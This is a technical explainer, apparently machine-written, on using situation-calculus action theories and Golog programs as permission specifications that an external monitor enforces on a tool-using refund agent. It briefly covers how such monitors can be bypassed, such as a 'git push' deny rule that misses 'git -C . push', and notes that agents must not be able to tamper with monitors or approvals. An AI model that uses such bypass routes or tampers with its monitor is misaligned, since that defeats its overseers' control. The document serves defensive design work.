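# Golog-style action theories as permission specifications for tool-using AI agents

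## Tool calls, action theories and Golog

A tool-using AI agent is a language model connected to software that carries out actions for it, such as looking up an order, sending an email or issuing a refund. A permission specification states which of those actions the agent may take and under what conditions. Developers write such specifications in many forms, from a few sentences of English to lists of forbidden commands. One form, the Golog-style action theory, comes from a branch of artificial intelligence decades older than language models. An *action theory* is a set of logical formulas giving the conditions under which each action is possible and the changes each action makes. *Golog* is a programming language whose programs run against an action theory. A Golog program can leave choices open, so it describes a set of allowed action sequences.

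Action theories and Golog were designed for robots and hand-written software agents. A language-model agent's behaviour comes from training, so there is no program text to inspect, and the records it works from may be out of date. How much action theories and Golog can guarantee under those conditions is an open question of some practical importance.

### The agent loop

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists a "Refund agent" among its examples. Suppose an online shop runs one with four tools: `get_order(o)` looks up order o, `refund(o,m)` pays back m dollars on it, `decline(o)` rejects the refund request, and `send_email(o,x)` sends the text x to the customer.

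A customer writes that order 17, which cost 300 dollars, arrived scratched. The shop's software passes the message to the model, together with the name of each tool and the arguments it takes. The model outputs a structured request, `get_order(17)`. The software queries the database and sends the result back to the model as the next part of the conversation. The model might then request `refund(17,60)`, and the software pays the refund and sends back a confirmation. The loop continues until the model replies without making a request. As Anthropic's *How tool use works* puts it, "The model never runs anything on its own." It receives each tool's description and results, but not its code.

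Each such request, with its arguments, is a *tool call*. The trained model's *learned policy*, a term from reinforcement learning, is how it chooses its next tool call. A shop's "refund policy" is a policy in a different sense, so *rules* is the safer word for it.

### Requests and barriers

The shop has two rules. Refunds on an order may not total more than the customer paid for it, and refunds that total over 100 dollars on one order need a manager's approval. The manager gives approval with `approve(o)` and can withdraw it with `revoke(o)`. The agent has neither tool.

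The easiest place to put the rules is the prompt, the text that the model receives before the customer's message. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* lists an agent offering "a refund it's not supposed to" as a risk, and recommends documenting the rules clearly in the prompt, with examples. It also recommends that a person confirm tool operations, which suggests that OpenAI doesn't consider the prompt sufficient on its own. The learned policy takes the rules as input along with whatever the customer has typed. Including them may make a bad call much rarer, but models sometimes break rules they can recite. If the model emits `refund(17,500)` anyway, nothing in the loop so far stops that request from reaching the payment system.

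A *monitor* is software outside the model that checks each requested tool call before it reaches the tool. Anthropic explains in the documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, that permission rules are "enforced by Claude Code, not by the model", while instructions in the prompt shape only what the model tries. Claude Code checks each requested call against deny rules first, then rules that ask the user, then allow rules, so a broad prohibition overrides a narrow permission. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a design in which a logic engine makes the decision, a denied action never reaches the tool, and the caller gets a message about the denial.

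A monitor can reliably block forbidden calls only if the agent can't tamper with it or bypass it. *Agenra* (2026), a language for agent permissions, aims to block forbidden calls even when the agent proposes them deliberately, so its design prevents the agent from changing the rules or issuing approvals. It also requires the monitor and its path to the tools to be protected against tampering. For the same reason, the manager must be the only one who can perform `approve(o)`. Every way of accessing the money must also go through the check. In an example from Claude Code's documentation, a rule that refuses commands beginning with `git push` doesn't match `git -C . push`, which does the same thing. For some tools, such as web search, Anthropic's servers usually run the call and return the result to the model before the developer's application sees anything, so a monitor inside the application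 would act too late to block the call.

Patterns over a single call have a more basic limit. No pattern over the tool's name and arguments can distinguish a first `refund(17,80)`, which is allowed, from a second, which is a violation because it brings the total refunded on order 17 to 160 dollars. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) instead uses small Python conditions that check a call's arguments and the state of the database. That would be enough for two rules, but with forty rules and a dozen tools, someone has to work out whether the conditions together allow an unwanted sequence of calls, which is hard to do by reading the code. With formulas about actions and their effects, a developer can try to prove that no such sequence is allowed.

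### Order 17 as a history

Here is how a monitor should treat a run of events on order 17, leaving out lookups and emails.

| Event | Monitor's decision | Refunded so far | Approval in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| `refund(17,60)` | let through | 60 | no |
| `refund(17,40)` | let through: 100 is not over 100 | 100 | no |
| `refund(17,10)` | block: the total would be 110 | 100 | no |
| `approve(17)` | none: the manager acts | 100 | yes |
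| `refund(17,150)` | let through | 250 | yes |
| `refund(17,60)` | block: 310 is more than the price | 250 | yes |
| `revoke(17)` | none: the manager acts | 250 | no |
| `refund(17,20)` | block: no approval | 250 | no |

The *situation calculus* is a logical language for describing runs like this one. All change in it comes from named *actions*, here the agent's four tools and the manager's two decisions. A *situation* is a history, meaning the sequence of actions performed since the start. The constant `S0` stands for the initial situation, in which nothing has happened yet, and `do(a,s)` stands for the situation that results from performing action a in situation s. After the first row of the table the situation is `do(refund(17,60), S0)`. After the last row it is

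`do(revoke(17), do(refund(17,150), do(approve(17), do(refund(17,40), do(refund(17,60), S0)))))`

which one reads from the inside out. The three blocked calls don't appear, because nobody performed them.

A history contains more information than a snapshot of the shop's database. If a manager approves order 17 and then revokes the approval, the order is unapproved again, but `do(revoke(17), do(approve(17), S0))` and `S0` are different situations. Facts and quantities that can vary between situations are called *fluents*, and their last argument is the situation. The two right-hand columns of the table show the fluents `refunded(17,s)`, which is a number, and `Approved(17,s)`, which is true or false. The 300 dollars the customer paid is the same in every situation, so it needs no situation argument.

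The remaining piece is `Poss(a,s)`, which holds when action a is possible in situation s. For a robot, "possible" has its ordinary meaning, so an empty gripper can't put down a cup. But if a shop's rules forbid a refund of 500 dollars on order 17, the shop wants `Poss(refund(17,500), s)` to be false even though the payment system might well carry out the refund. This stretches the original idea, but it has long been done. *A Situation Calculus Approach to Modeling and Programming Agents*, by Lespérance, Levesque and Reiter, describes a system of meeting-scheduling agents in which an agent can add an entry to a user's calendar only if the slot is free, which is a fact about the calendar, and the agent is that user's schedule manager, which is a matter of authority.

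Reading `Poss` as permission makes the accuracy of the action theory depend on enforcement. A formula about a robot's gripper is true or false of the gripper whatever anyone does. The formula for `refund` describes a shop in which forbidden refunds never happen, and the real shop fits that description only as long as a monitor blocks them. The monitor can block the agent's calls, but it can't stop a manager from revoking an approval. This makes `revoke(o)` an *uncontrollable action*, which the specification has to account for.

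A full action theory has a *precondition axiom* for each action, stating exactly when `Poss` holds; a *successor-state axiom* for each fluent, giving its value after any action; and a description of the initial situation. The textbooks also add some general axioms, for instance that `approve(17)` and `revoke(17)` are different actions.

### From McCarthy to Golog

John McCarthy set out the first version in *Situations, Actions, and Causal Laws*, a Stanford memo of July 1963. He wanted a formal language for the Advice Taker, a planned program that would decide what to do by reasoning from facts, and whose behaviour people could improve by giving it new facts instead of rewriting it. McCarthy (1963) defined a situation as the complete state of affairs at an instant, and took the word "fluent" from Newton. His main example is a monkey in a room with a box and bananas out of reach. He derives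 that the monkey can get the bananas from seven statements about moving, climbing and reaching.

The memo barely covered what actions leave unchanged, and this soon became a problem. McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, tried to prove that one person could telephone another after looking up the number. The proof failed until they added the assumption that someone who has a telephone still has it after consulting the phone book. They called this the *frame problem*. Lespérance and his co-authors put the number of such assumptions at around 2 × A × F for A actions and F fluents, which makes 40,000 for a business with a hundred actions and two hundred fluents. Without a formula stating that sending an email leaves the refund total unchanged, a permission monitor can't derive the total after an email, and so can't determine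 whether the next refund is permitted.

In 1991 Raymond Reiter published the solution now in general use. Each fluent gets a single axiom covering every action that can change it, so all other actions leave it as it was. This assumes that the axioms are complete. If a clerk can also grant refunds by telephone and no axiom mentions it, the theory will yield a wrong total with no sign of the error. In Reiter's version situations are histories, as in the account of order 17 above. His 2001 book *Knowledge in Action* became the standard treatment, and *On the Size Complexity and Decidability of First-Order Progression* (2026) still cites it for the basic definitions.

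Brachman and Levesque (2005) note in their lecture slides that the basic calculus has, among other limits, no clock, no hidden outside events, no simultaneous actions and no actions made of smaller parts. Each of these limits matters to a shop. A rule that allows refunds for thirty days needs a clock. A revocation that hasn't yet reached the monitor's records is a hidden event. A model can also make several tool calls in one response, so the monitor must order them before checking them. The formal results in *Agenra* likewise assume one call at a time.

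Golog supplies the actions made of smaller parts. Its name stands for "alGOl in LOGic", after the programming language Algol. *Golog* (Levesque, Reiter and colleagues, 1997) presented it as a language whose interpreter keeps a model of the world, built from the programmer's axioms about preconditions, effects and the initial state. *IndiGolog* (De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues) describes the approach as a middle ground between planning, where a program searches for any sequence of actions that reaches a goal, and ordinary programming, where the programmer fixes every step. *High-level Programming in the Situation Calculus* (Lespérance, 2024) gives the example of a lift at floor 4 with calls from floors 3 and 5. The program tells the lift to serve a nearest waiting floor until none is left, then park. Both floors are equally near, so the program permits either order. The interpreter finds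 a sequence that satisfies all the axioms, such as going down to 3, up to 5 and then down to the ground floor.

Later versions added concurrent processes (ConGolog) and execution that takes in new information as it runs (IndiGolog). The original Golog interpreter searched through the whole program before performing any action. In IndiGolog, the programmer marks the parts that need such a search, and elsewhere something outside the interpreter may make the open choices. A learned policy could do this. The shop's program might require the agent to look up the order, then either decline or refund some amount, then write to the customer. The model would choose the branch and the amount from the options the program allows. *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains* (2025) combines language models with the Golog family for a different purpose, producing simplified versions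 of planning problems.

### Stating, proving and enforcing

The shop can rely on any of this only if it can state its rules, the stated rules match what it wants, and a learned policy can be made to follow them. These three conditions are easy to confuse.

Even a rule as short as the one about 100 dollars is harder to state exactly than it looks. In the table, the manager revokes the approval after 250 dollars have already gone out. The English sentence leaves open whether order 17 is now in breach, but a formula has to settle it. The table is based on the assumption that approval has to be in force at the moment of payment, so the order isn't in breach. Other rules are hard to write as formulas because they depend on facts that the shop's database doesn't record. "Be courteous to customers" is a good instruction, for example, but no record shows whether an email is courteous.

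A precise rule can also be wrong. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which writes its permissions in another logic-based rule language, warns that "determinism is not the same as correctness". Suppose the shop's developer writes a rule that compares each refund with 100 dollars but forgets the running total. The monitor will enforce that rule correctly and let three refunds of 100 dollars go out on order 17 without approval. An attempt to prove that unapproved refunds never total more than 100 dollars would fail and could turn up those three calls, but somebody has to think of the statement to prove. As *Agenra* points out, the monitor cannot enforce a requirement that is missing from the rules.

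Enforcing correct rules on the agent is a separate task, and a proof about the rules may not cover it. *NOMOS* (2026) describes an earlier system, VeriGuard, which verifies its policy code before deployment but relies on a language model during each check to match the agent's data to the code's arguments. If the agent means order 17 but the model supplies order 71, the verified code correctly evaluates order 71 instead of order 17.

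Even a flawless monitor can only block actions, so *conformance*, the share of runs with no violation of the written specification, is a weak measure of an agent by itself. It must be paired with *safe success*, the share of tasks completed correctly with no violation. An agent that calls `decline(o)` on every order has perfect conformance, but its safe success can be no higher than the share of customers who should have been turned down.

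## Writing permissions as preconditions and effects

The refund agent's action theory has a precondition axiom for each of the six actions, a successor-state axiom for each of three fluents, and a description of the initial situation. The fluents are `total(o,s)`, the dollars refunded on order o so far (written `refunded` in the account of order 17 above); `Read(o,s)`, which is true once the agent has looked up the order; and `Approved(o,s)`. In the formulas, `∧` means "and", `∨` "or", `¬` "not", `→` "if … then", `≡` "exactly when", `∃m` "for some m" and `∀o` "for every o".

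### The refund axioms

Both of the shop's rules concern `refund`, so its precondition axiom does most of the work:

```
Poss(refund(o,m), s) ≡
    Read(o,s)
  ∧ m > 0
  ∧ total(o,s) + m ≤ paid(o)
  ∧ (total(o,s) + m > 100 → Approved(o,s))
```

A refund of m dollars on order o is possible exactly when the agent has looked up the order, m is greater than zero, the new refund total is no more than the customer paid, and, if that total is over 100 dollars, a manager's approval is in force.

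An "if … then" formula is true whenever its "if" part is false, so the last line allows a total of exactly 100 dollars without approval. It tests the new total because testing m alone would repeat the mistake of ignoring the running total. The condition `m > 0` rules out negative refunds. If the payment system accepted `refund(17,-200)`, the total would fall and make room for more refunds. The shop adds `Read(o,s)`, which comes from neither rule, so that the agent doesn't refund an order it hasn't looked at.

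The other five axioms have `True` on the right-hand side, as in `Poss(decline(o), s) ≡ True`. For the agent's own tools this is a choice, since the shop has no rule about them. `approve` and `revoke` need `True` because the monitor can't block the manager. A narrower condition would only be a prediction of what managers do, and the theory would be false whenever a manager did something else.

The successor-state axioms are:

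```
total(o, do(a,s)) = n ≡
    ∃m (a = refund(o,m) ∧ n = total(o,s) + m)
  ∨ (n = total(o,s) ∧ ¬∃m a = refund(o,m))

Read(o, do(a,s)) ≡ a = get_order(o) ∨ Read(o,s)

Approved(o, do(a,s)) ≡
    a = approve(o) ∨ (Approved(o,s) ∧ a ≠ revoke(o))
```

Refunding an amount on an order adds that amount to the order's refund total, and no other action changes the total. An order becomes read only by the agent looking it up, and it stays read after that. The manager's approval of an order takes effect when it is given and stays in force until an action revokes it.

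The initial description is short:

```
total(o,S0) = 0     ¬Read(o,S0)     ¬Approved(o,S0)     paid(17) = 300
```

The zero is right only if nobody has refunded anything yet. If staff paid back 80 dollars on order 17 last week, the initial description has to give 80, or the monitor will allow another 100 dollars in refunds without approval.

Suppose the agent calls `get_order(17)`, and let `S1` be the resulting situation, `do(get_order(17), S0)`. The axiom for `Read` makes `Read(17,S1)` true, because the action was a lookup of order 17. The lookup was neither a refund nor an approval, so `total(17,S1)` is still 0 and `Approved(17,S1)` is still false.

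Next the agent requests `refund(17,60)`. It has read the order, 60 is positive, 0 + 60 is at most 300, and 60 isn't over 100, so `Poss` holds and the monitor allows the call. In the new situation, `S2 = do(refund(17,60), S1)`, the total is 0 + 60 = 60. `refund(17,40)` is now possible, but `refund(17,50)` isn't, because it would bring the total to 110 with no approval in force.

Brachman and Levesque distinguish the two kinds of question answered here as *projection* (what is true after a given sequence of actions) and *legality* (whether each action in the sequence was possible when its turn came). *Regression* replaces a statement about a later situation with an equivalent one about an earlier situation. For example, by the axiom, "the total after `refund(17,60)` is at most 300" is equivalent to "the total before it is at most 240".

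### The frame problem

Neither step needed a separate formula stating that looking up an order does not change the refund total. Without a solution to the frame problem, the shop's six actions and three fluents would need about 36 such formulas, and each new tool would add six more.

Reiter's solution starts from the changes alone. Brachman and Levesque derive it in steps that carry over directly to `Approved`. The developer first writes down what each action does:

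```
Approved(o, do(approve(o),s))
¬Approved(o, do(revoke(o),s))
```

These formulas leave open whether an approval survives an email. The developer then assumes that they cover every way in which approval can change:

```
¬Approved(o,s) ∧ Approved(o,do(a,s)) → a = approve(o)
Approved(o,s) ∧ ¬Approved(o,do(a,s)) → a = revoke(o)
```

The upper formula means that if approval has just come into force, the action was `approve(o)`. The lower one means that if approval has just lapsed, the action was `revoke(o)`. Equivalently, an approval in force stays in force after any action except `revoke(o)`, including emails, lookups, refunds and calls to any tool the shop adds later. Such formulas are called *explanation closure* axioms, and they replace all the separate statements about what stays the same.

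The derivation also requires that no action both grant and withdraw the same approval, and that different action terms stand for different actions. Without the second requirement, `send_email(17,x)` and `revoke(17)` could be two names for one action. Under both requirements, the four formulas together are equivalent to the single successor-state axiom for `Approved`.

An axiom gets longer with each action that can change its fluent. With most business tools, few actions affect each fluent, so the axioms stay short. A tool that restores the database from a backup is an exception because it would have to appear in every axiom.

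### What the axioms leave out

The assumption that the axioms list every change is convenient for emails but can be dangerous for a new tool. Suppose the shop adds `exchange(o)`, which swaps a scratched item for a cheaper one and pays back the difference, and nobody edits the axiom for `total`. The theory then implies that exchanges leave the total unchanged. If an exchange on order 17 pays back 80 dollars, the monitor still computes a total of 0 and allows `refund(17,100)`, so the customer receives 180 dollars without approval.

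The same assumption covers changes that no tool causes, such as a customer's bank reversing a card payment or an approval lapsing after a week. The developer has to add uncontrollable actions for these, such as `chargeback(o,m)` and `lapse(o)`, include them in the right axioms, and have software report them to the monitor.

No general method exists for finding everything that belongs on the list. *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem*, a paper on an alternative to listing every non-change, suggests that an "ultimate limitation" may be the lack of a uniform way to decide which agents can affect which fluents. This is easier for a shop than for most, because it can look up every program and employee account with permission to write to the refunds table. No such list of effects exists for a tool that runs arbitrary commands.

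Brachman and Levesque add that the solution depends on actions having deterministic effects. A refund's effect isn't quite deterministic, since the payment processor may reject it. The axiom for `total` would then count 60 dollars that were never refunded, and the monitor might later block a refund that the customer is owed. The usual remedy is to treat the processor's response as a separate, uncontrollable event. But if the total rises only when the processor confirms, the agent can request 100 dollars twice before the first confirmation arrives, and both requests pass. It is safer to raise the total when the agent requests the refund and lower it if the processor reports a failure.

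Rejected payments are also an example of the *qualification problem*, the difficulty of listing everything an action requires. A refund needs an open card account, a working network connection, a processor that hasn't suspended the shop, and endless other conditions. Yet the `≡` in the precondition axiom means that the four listed conditions are sufficient.

In a permission specification, the two directions of `≡` have different uses. The monitor needs "possible only if these conditions hold" to block calls, while a planner needs "possible if these conditions hold" to rely on a call working. A missing physical condition affects only the planner, because the agent makes a permitted call that fails and returns an error message. A missing rule is worse, because a call that should have been blocked succeeds. The shop can at least declare its list of rules complete, since it decides what they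 are, but nobody can do this for the physical conditions. Managers will still think of exceptions later, such as orders under investigation for fraud.

The *ramification problem* concerns indirect effects. Suppose a warranty ends when the shop has refunded the full price. No action is called `end_warranty`. The last refund ends it, and earlier refunds don't. A developer can write this into a successor-state axiom:

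```
Warranty(o, do(a,s)) ≡ Warranty(o,s)
  ∧ ¬∃m (a = refund(o,m) ∧ total(o,s) + m = paid(o))
```

Under this axiom, the warranty is in force after an action exactly when it was in force before and the action wasn't a refund that brought the total up to the price. That works until someone adds `exchange(o)` to the axiom for `total` and forgets to update this one. Defining `Warranty(o,s)` as an abbreviation for `total(o,s) < paid(o)` is less fragile, because the warranty then reflects every change to the total. The abbreviation is possible only because comparing the total with the price is enough to determine whether the warranty is in force. If warranties also expire after two years, `Warranty` needs its own axiom again, and the developer has to trace the indirect effects by hand.

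### Possible and permitted

The refund axiom combines two kinds of condition in one predicate. A refund of minus 50 dollars may be impossible for the payment system to carry out, whereas a refund of 110 dollars without approval is possible but forbidden. A specification can separate these conditions with two predicates, such as `Can(a,s)` for what would work and `May(a,s)` for what the rules allow, and define `Poss(a,s)` as their conjunction. Some situation-calculus models of games similarly use `Poss` for physical possibility and `Legal` for the rules of the game.

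Using separate predicates doesn't change the monitor's decisions, but the message about a blocked call can then show whether the agent should correct the amount or ask for approval. The theory can also describe breaches as real events. Suppose an employee bypasses the monitor and refunds 150 dollars on order 17 without approval. The successor-state axioms still give the right total, since they don't mention `Poss`. But if `Poss` includes the rules, the history isn't legal in Brachman and Levesque's sense, and neither is any continuation of it. A theory that covers what the agent should do after a breach must treat such histories as possible even though they break the rules.

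### Prohibitions as preconditions

A rule about one action is simple to write into `Poss`, but a rule about states takes more work because several actions might bring about the forbidden state. *Making Golog Norm Compliant* (Gabaldon, 2011) handles such rules by using regression, for each action, to turn "the forbidden condition holds afterwards" into a statement about the present situation. The negation of that statement becomes a further precondition of the action. If the shop forbids `total(o,s) > paid(o)`, regressing this condition through `refund(o,m)` and negating the result gives `total(o,s) + m ≤ paid(o)`, which is the third line of the refund axiom.

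Gabaldon's example is a robot in a university building that must not be in a room during a lecture. Entering room x gains the precondition that no lecture is going on in x. Waiting has nothing to do with location, but it also gains a precondition, that the robot isn't in a room with a lecture. When a lecture starts in the robot's room, the robot can no longer wait, paint or pick up books, and can only move to another room. Gabaldon reads this as an obligation to leave immediately. If there are lectures in all the neighbouring rooms too, the robot has no possible action.

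The procedure has several advantages. Every run of a Golog program on the modified theory complies with the rules. The monitor needs to check only simplified versions of the rules that bear on the requested action, rather than every rule at every step. The program itself is unchanged and loses only its forbidden runs, whereas an earlier system that Gabaldon discusses removes any plan containing a forbidden action.

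The refund agent can get stuck just as the robot can. Suppose the shop writes its approval rule as a constraint on states: no order may have more than 100 dollars refunded on it without approval in force. In the run of events on order 17, the manager revokes approval when the total is 250, which violates the constraint. Sending an email doesn't end the violation, so `send_email` becomes impossible, even for order 18, because the constraint covers all orders. Only `approve(17)` would free the agent, and the agent doesn't have that tool. The procedure would also give `revoke(17)` the precondition that the total is at most 100, but this can't stop a manager from revoking approval. The refund axiom avoids both problems by requiring approval only at the moment of payment.

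An agent can obey any set of prohibitions on its own actions by doing nothing. It runs out of permitted options when a rule covers states that others can bring about, or when a rule requires it to act. For example, a shop might want every complaint answered the same day, but none answered before a manager has reviewed it. If the manager is away, the agent breaks a rule whether it answers or waits. With both rules in `Poss`, the theory doesn't specify which breach is less serious. Gabaldon assumes that the agent never violates its rules, and leaves violations and penalties to future work. Stopping and calling a person is usually the right outcome for payments, but it is less satisfactory for the robot in the lecture room, which breaks its rule by standing still.

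### Ranking the breaches

Claßen and Delgrande's *Dyadic Obligations over Complex Actions as Deontic Constraints in the Situation Calculus* (2020) leaves forbidden actions possible and ranks them by how bad they are. It starts from a puzzle in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. Smith should not murder Jones, but if he does, he should do so gently. If Smith murders Jones, the standard system implies that he ought to, which contradicts the first rule. The paper gives a milder version for robots, in which a robot should not touch the antique vase, but if it has to move the vase, it should do so gently.

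Their rules have the form "if the agent is committed to doing this, it ought to do that", and a procedure sorts them into levels. Level 0 contains every rule. A rule also belongs to the next level if its "if" part can't come true while the agent obeys all the rules at the current level. Level 1 contains only the rule about moving the vase gently, because level 0 forbids touching the vase. Level 2 is empty. An action's rank is the lowest level at which it obeys every rule, so leaving the vase alone has rank 0, moving it gently has rank 1, and moving it roughly has rank 2.

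The ranks then go into the action theory as ordinary axioms:

```
ideal(S0) = 0
ideal(do(a,s)) = ideal(s) + bad(a,s)
```

Here `bad(a,s)` is the rank of action a, and `ideal(s)` is the sum of ranks so far, so despite the name a higher value is worse. A planner looks for the sequence with the lowest sum. The rank of a bad action stays in the sum permanently. Claßen and Delgrande prove that, under certain conditions, these axioms give exactly the ranking that the rules define, so existing planners can use them without new reasoning software.

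The shop's rules don't fit those conditions well. The proof assumes that an action's rank is the same in every situation. Claßen and Delgrande guarantee this for rules that mention no fluents, but the 100-dollar rule mentions two. Claßen and Delgrande also leave out preconditions and handle only rules about single actions or two consecutive actions.

The ranking can also have odd consequences. In one of their examples, people shouldn't eat with their hands, except for pizza, which they should eat with their hands. Eating pizza correctly gets rank 1 and not eating it gets rank 0, so the theory favours avoiding pizza, a result they call "perhaps undesired". A shop could easily write similar rules that send refunds to the customer's card but issue refunds on gift orders as store credit. A planner minimising the sum would then prefer declining refunds on gift orders to issuing them as store credit,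 which lowers safe success without improving conformance.

What speaks for ranking is that it still gives an answer when every option breaks a rule. A monitor could use it by permitting a call only when no available alternative is less bad:

```
May(a,s) ≡ ∀b (Can(b,s) → bad(a,s) ≤ bad(b,s))
```

where b ranges over everything the agent could do next, including waiting. But "refunds never exceed the price" would then hold only as long as something better was available. Sums also allow trade-offs, since two breaches of rank 1 count the same as one of rank 2. For limits on money, a shop has good reason to keep the rules in `Poss` and to rank only the duties that can conflict, such as answering complaints on time.

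A follow-up by the same authors, *Towards a Temporal Account of Contrary-to-Duty Constraints over Complex Actions*, extends the rules to longer programs and to actions the agent intends to perform later. This helps with rules such as "if you are going to refund more than 100 dollars, write to the customer first". Applying such a rule requires knowing what the agent is going to do. A planner has that information because it built the plan, but a monitor in front of a language model receives only the next tool call.

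### Rules about the past

Some rules depend on what happened earlier, but the axioms so far refer only to the current values of the fluents. Action formalisms usually assume that these values determine what is possible next, which is called the *Markov property*. *Non-Markovian Control in the Situation Calculus* (Gabaldon 2002) drops this assumption and lets axioms refer directly to past situations. *Precondition Control and the Progression Algorithm* (Gabaldon 2004) gives the example of a computer that allows two log-on attempts. Logging on is possible only if the password is correct and the computer hasn't refused two attempts since the last successful log-on, if there has been one.

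Suppose the refund shop rules that once the agent has declined an order, it may not refund it until a manager approves. Writing `s1 ⊏ s2` for "s1 is an earlier part of the history s2" and `⊑` for "earlier or the same", the extra precondition on `refund(o,m)` is:

```
¬∃s1 ( do(decline(o),s1) ⊑ s
       ∧ ¬∃s2 ( do(decline(o),s1) ⊏ do(approve(o),s2) ⊑ s ) )
```

In words: the history contains no refusal of this order without a later approval. The same rule also works with a new fluent that keeps track of the relevant fact:

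```
Declined(o, do(a,s)) ≡
    a = decline(o) ∨ (Declined(o,s) ∧ a ≠ approve(o))
```

An order then counts as declined exactly when the agent has just declined it, or it already counted as declined and the latest action wasn't an approval. With `¬Declined(o,S0)` in the initial description, the precondition simplifies to `¬Declined(o,s)`. The history version puts the whole rule in one place and needs no extra fluent that someone could forget to update. The fluent version lets the monitor store one bit per order instead of searching the full history at each call. Gabaldon (2004) describes how to translate some history-dependent theories into ordinary ones, and the 2011 procedure uses extra fluents of this kind for deadlines. A developer can therefore write and review the history version and run the fluent version.

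Preconditions that check the history can't enforce every rule about time. Gabaldon (2004) converts rules containing "always", "until" and "sometime" into conditions on the history so far, to prune a planner's search. The condition for "sometime" is `True`, because an agent that hasn't yet emailed a customer might still do so later. A precondition built this way therefore never blocks anything. A history can also pass every check after a duty has become impossible for the agent to meet alone. If the shop owes at least 50 dollars on every damaged order and the agent declines order 17 before paying, no precondition has failed, but the agent can no longer meet the duty without a manager's help.

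Deadlines make such duties checkable. *Specifying an Obligation Taxonomy in the Non-Markovian Situation Calculus* (Kalala, Kiringa and Yeap, 2025) adds times to actions and distinguishes several kinds of obligation, each with its own violation condition. An *achievement* obligation requires something to be true at least once within an interval, such as an email to the customer before Friday. A *maintenance* obligation requires it to be true throughout the interval. A *perdurant* obligation stays in force after its deadline, so a refund due on Friday is late on Saturday but still owed.

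Kalala and colleagues also add a compensation action, which becomes both possible and required once someone has violated an obligation. For simplicity, they assume that nobody violates the duty to compensate. In a shop, the compensation might be a voucher for a late refund. A monitor that only blocks calls can't make an agent send the voucher, so other software would have to send it.

This approach represents duties and breaches explicitly, without the levels and ranks of Claßen and Delgrande, but the formulas need care. For one kind of achievement obligation, the printed violation condition is that every situation lies within the interval *and* the required fact is false there:

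```
∀s ( s1 ⊑ s ⊑ s2 ∧ ¬φ[s] )
```

where `φ[s]` means that the required fact holds in s. There are infinitely many situations and only finitely many between `s1` and `s2`, so this formula is always false, and no missed email would ever count as a violation. With `→` in place of `∧`, it would mean that the fact was false throughout the interval. The paper's four correctness lemmas don't reveal the slip, because they cover only perdurant obligations and those in force at a single moment.

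## Writing permitted procedures as Golog programs

Some of a shop's rules concern the sequence of steps. For refund requests, this shop wants the agent to pick a request, look up the order, either refund or decline it, and then send the customer one message. The refund axioms enforce only a small part of this procedure. They stop the agent from refunding an order it hasn't looked up, but they still allow it to decline a request without looking up the order, write to the customer before deciding, or send more than one message.

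Preconditions could cover the rest with one more fluent, `stage(o,s)`, which starts at 0. `get_order(o)` would require stage 0 and raise it to 1, `refund(o,m)` and `decline(o)` would require stage 1 and raise it to 2, and `send_email(o,x)` would require stage 2 and raise it to 3. A Golog program keeps the procedure in one place, whereas this encoding spreads it over four precondition axioms and a successor-state axiom that a reader has to piece together.

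Software can generate the bookkeeping from the program. *Exploiting Procedural Domain Control Knowledge in State-of-the-Art Planners* (Baier, Fritz and McIlraith, 2007) gives an algorithm that turns a program in a Golog-like language into a state variable, which the actions' preconditions check and their effects advance. The choice between preconditions and a program therefore depends mostly on who has to read the rule. The limit on refunds applies whatever the agent is doing, so it belongs in `Poss`. The rule that the agent sends one message, after the decision, makes sense only as part of a procedure and is easier to write as a program.

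### The constructs

In the following list, δ stands for any program and φ for any condition on the current situation.

```
a          perform the action a
φ?         go on only if φ holds now (a test)
δ1 ; δ2    do δ1, then δ2
δ1 | δ2    do either δ1 or δ2
π x. δ     choose a value for x, then do δ with that value
δ*         do δ any number of times, including none
```

Golog also has named procedures, conditionals and loops. `if φ then δ1 else δ2` behaves like `(φ? ; δ1) | (¬φ? ; δ2)`, and `while φ do δ` like `(φ? ; δ)* ; ¬φ?`. The last three constructs in the list leave open which branch to take, which value to use and how many times to repeat. In a permission specification, the learned policy makes these choices.

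The shop's procedure is:

```
handle     =  π o. ( Requested(o)? ; get_order(o) ; decide(o) ; notify(o) )
decide(o)  =  (π m. refund(o,m)) | decline(o)
notify(o)  =  π x. send_email(o,x)
```

`Requested(o)` is true of the orders whose customers have asked for a refund, so the test limits the choice of o to those orders. The program can leave out the price and the 100-dollar limit because an action in a Golog program must also satisfy its precondition axiom.

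### What may come next

The original definition of Golog related the situation where a program starts to the situations where it can end. A monitor has to decide about each call in the middle of a run, so it needs a definition that works step by step. De Giacomo, Lespérance and Levesque (2000), in *ConGolog, a concurrent programming language based on the situation calculus*, supply one with two predicates. `Trans(δ,s,δ',s')` holds if one step of program δ in situation s can lead to situation s' with program δ' still to be done. `Final(δ,s)` holds if δ may stop in s. With a later change to the treatment of tests, the rules are:

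| Program | Steps it can take in s (`Trans`) | May it stop in s? (`Final`) |
|---|---|---|
| action `a` | a itself, if `Poss(a,s)` holds; `nil` remains | no |
| test `φ?` | none | only if φ holds in s |
| sequence `δ1 ; δ2` | any step of δ1, after which the rest of δ1 and then δ2 remain; if δ1 may stop, also any step of δ2 | only if both parts may |
| branch between δ1 and δ2 | any step of either side; the other side drops out | if at least one side may |
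| choice `π x. δ` | any step that δ can take for some value of x | if δ may for some value of x |
| repetition `δ*` | any step of δ, after which the rest of δ and then `δ*` remain | yes |

Here `nil` is the empty program, which can always stop and never takes a step.

Once the agent has called `get_order(17)`, the program `decide(17) ; notify(17)` remains. If the agent now requests `refund(17,60)`, the sequence can take this step if `decide(17)` can. Since `decide(17)` is a branch, it can take the step if its alternative `π m. refund(17,m)` can, which requires some value of m that works. The value 60 works if `Poss(refund(17,60), s)` holds, and it does by the refund axiom. The step completes `decide(17)`, so `notify(17)` remains.

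If the agent instead requests `send_email(17,x)` straight after the lookup, the call could only come from `notify(17)`, which requires `decide(17)` to be final. A branch is final if one of its sides is, but each side here consists of an action that nobody has performed yet. `Trans` therefore doesn't hold, and the email has to wait. A full run looks like this, with no approval in force:

| Latest call | Program remaining | Calls allowed next | May stop? |
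|---|---|---|---|
| none | `handle` | `get_order(o)` for any requested order | no |
| `get_order(17)` | `decide(17) ; notify(17)` | `decline(17)`, or `refund(17,m)` for m up to 100 | no |
| `refund(17,60)` | `notify(17)` | `send_email(17,x)` with any text | no |
| `send_email(17,x)` | `nil` | none | yes |

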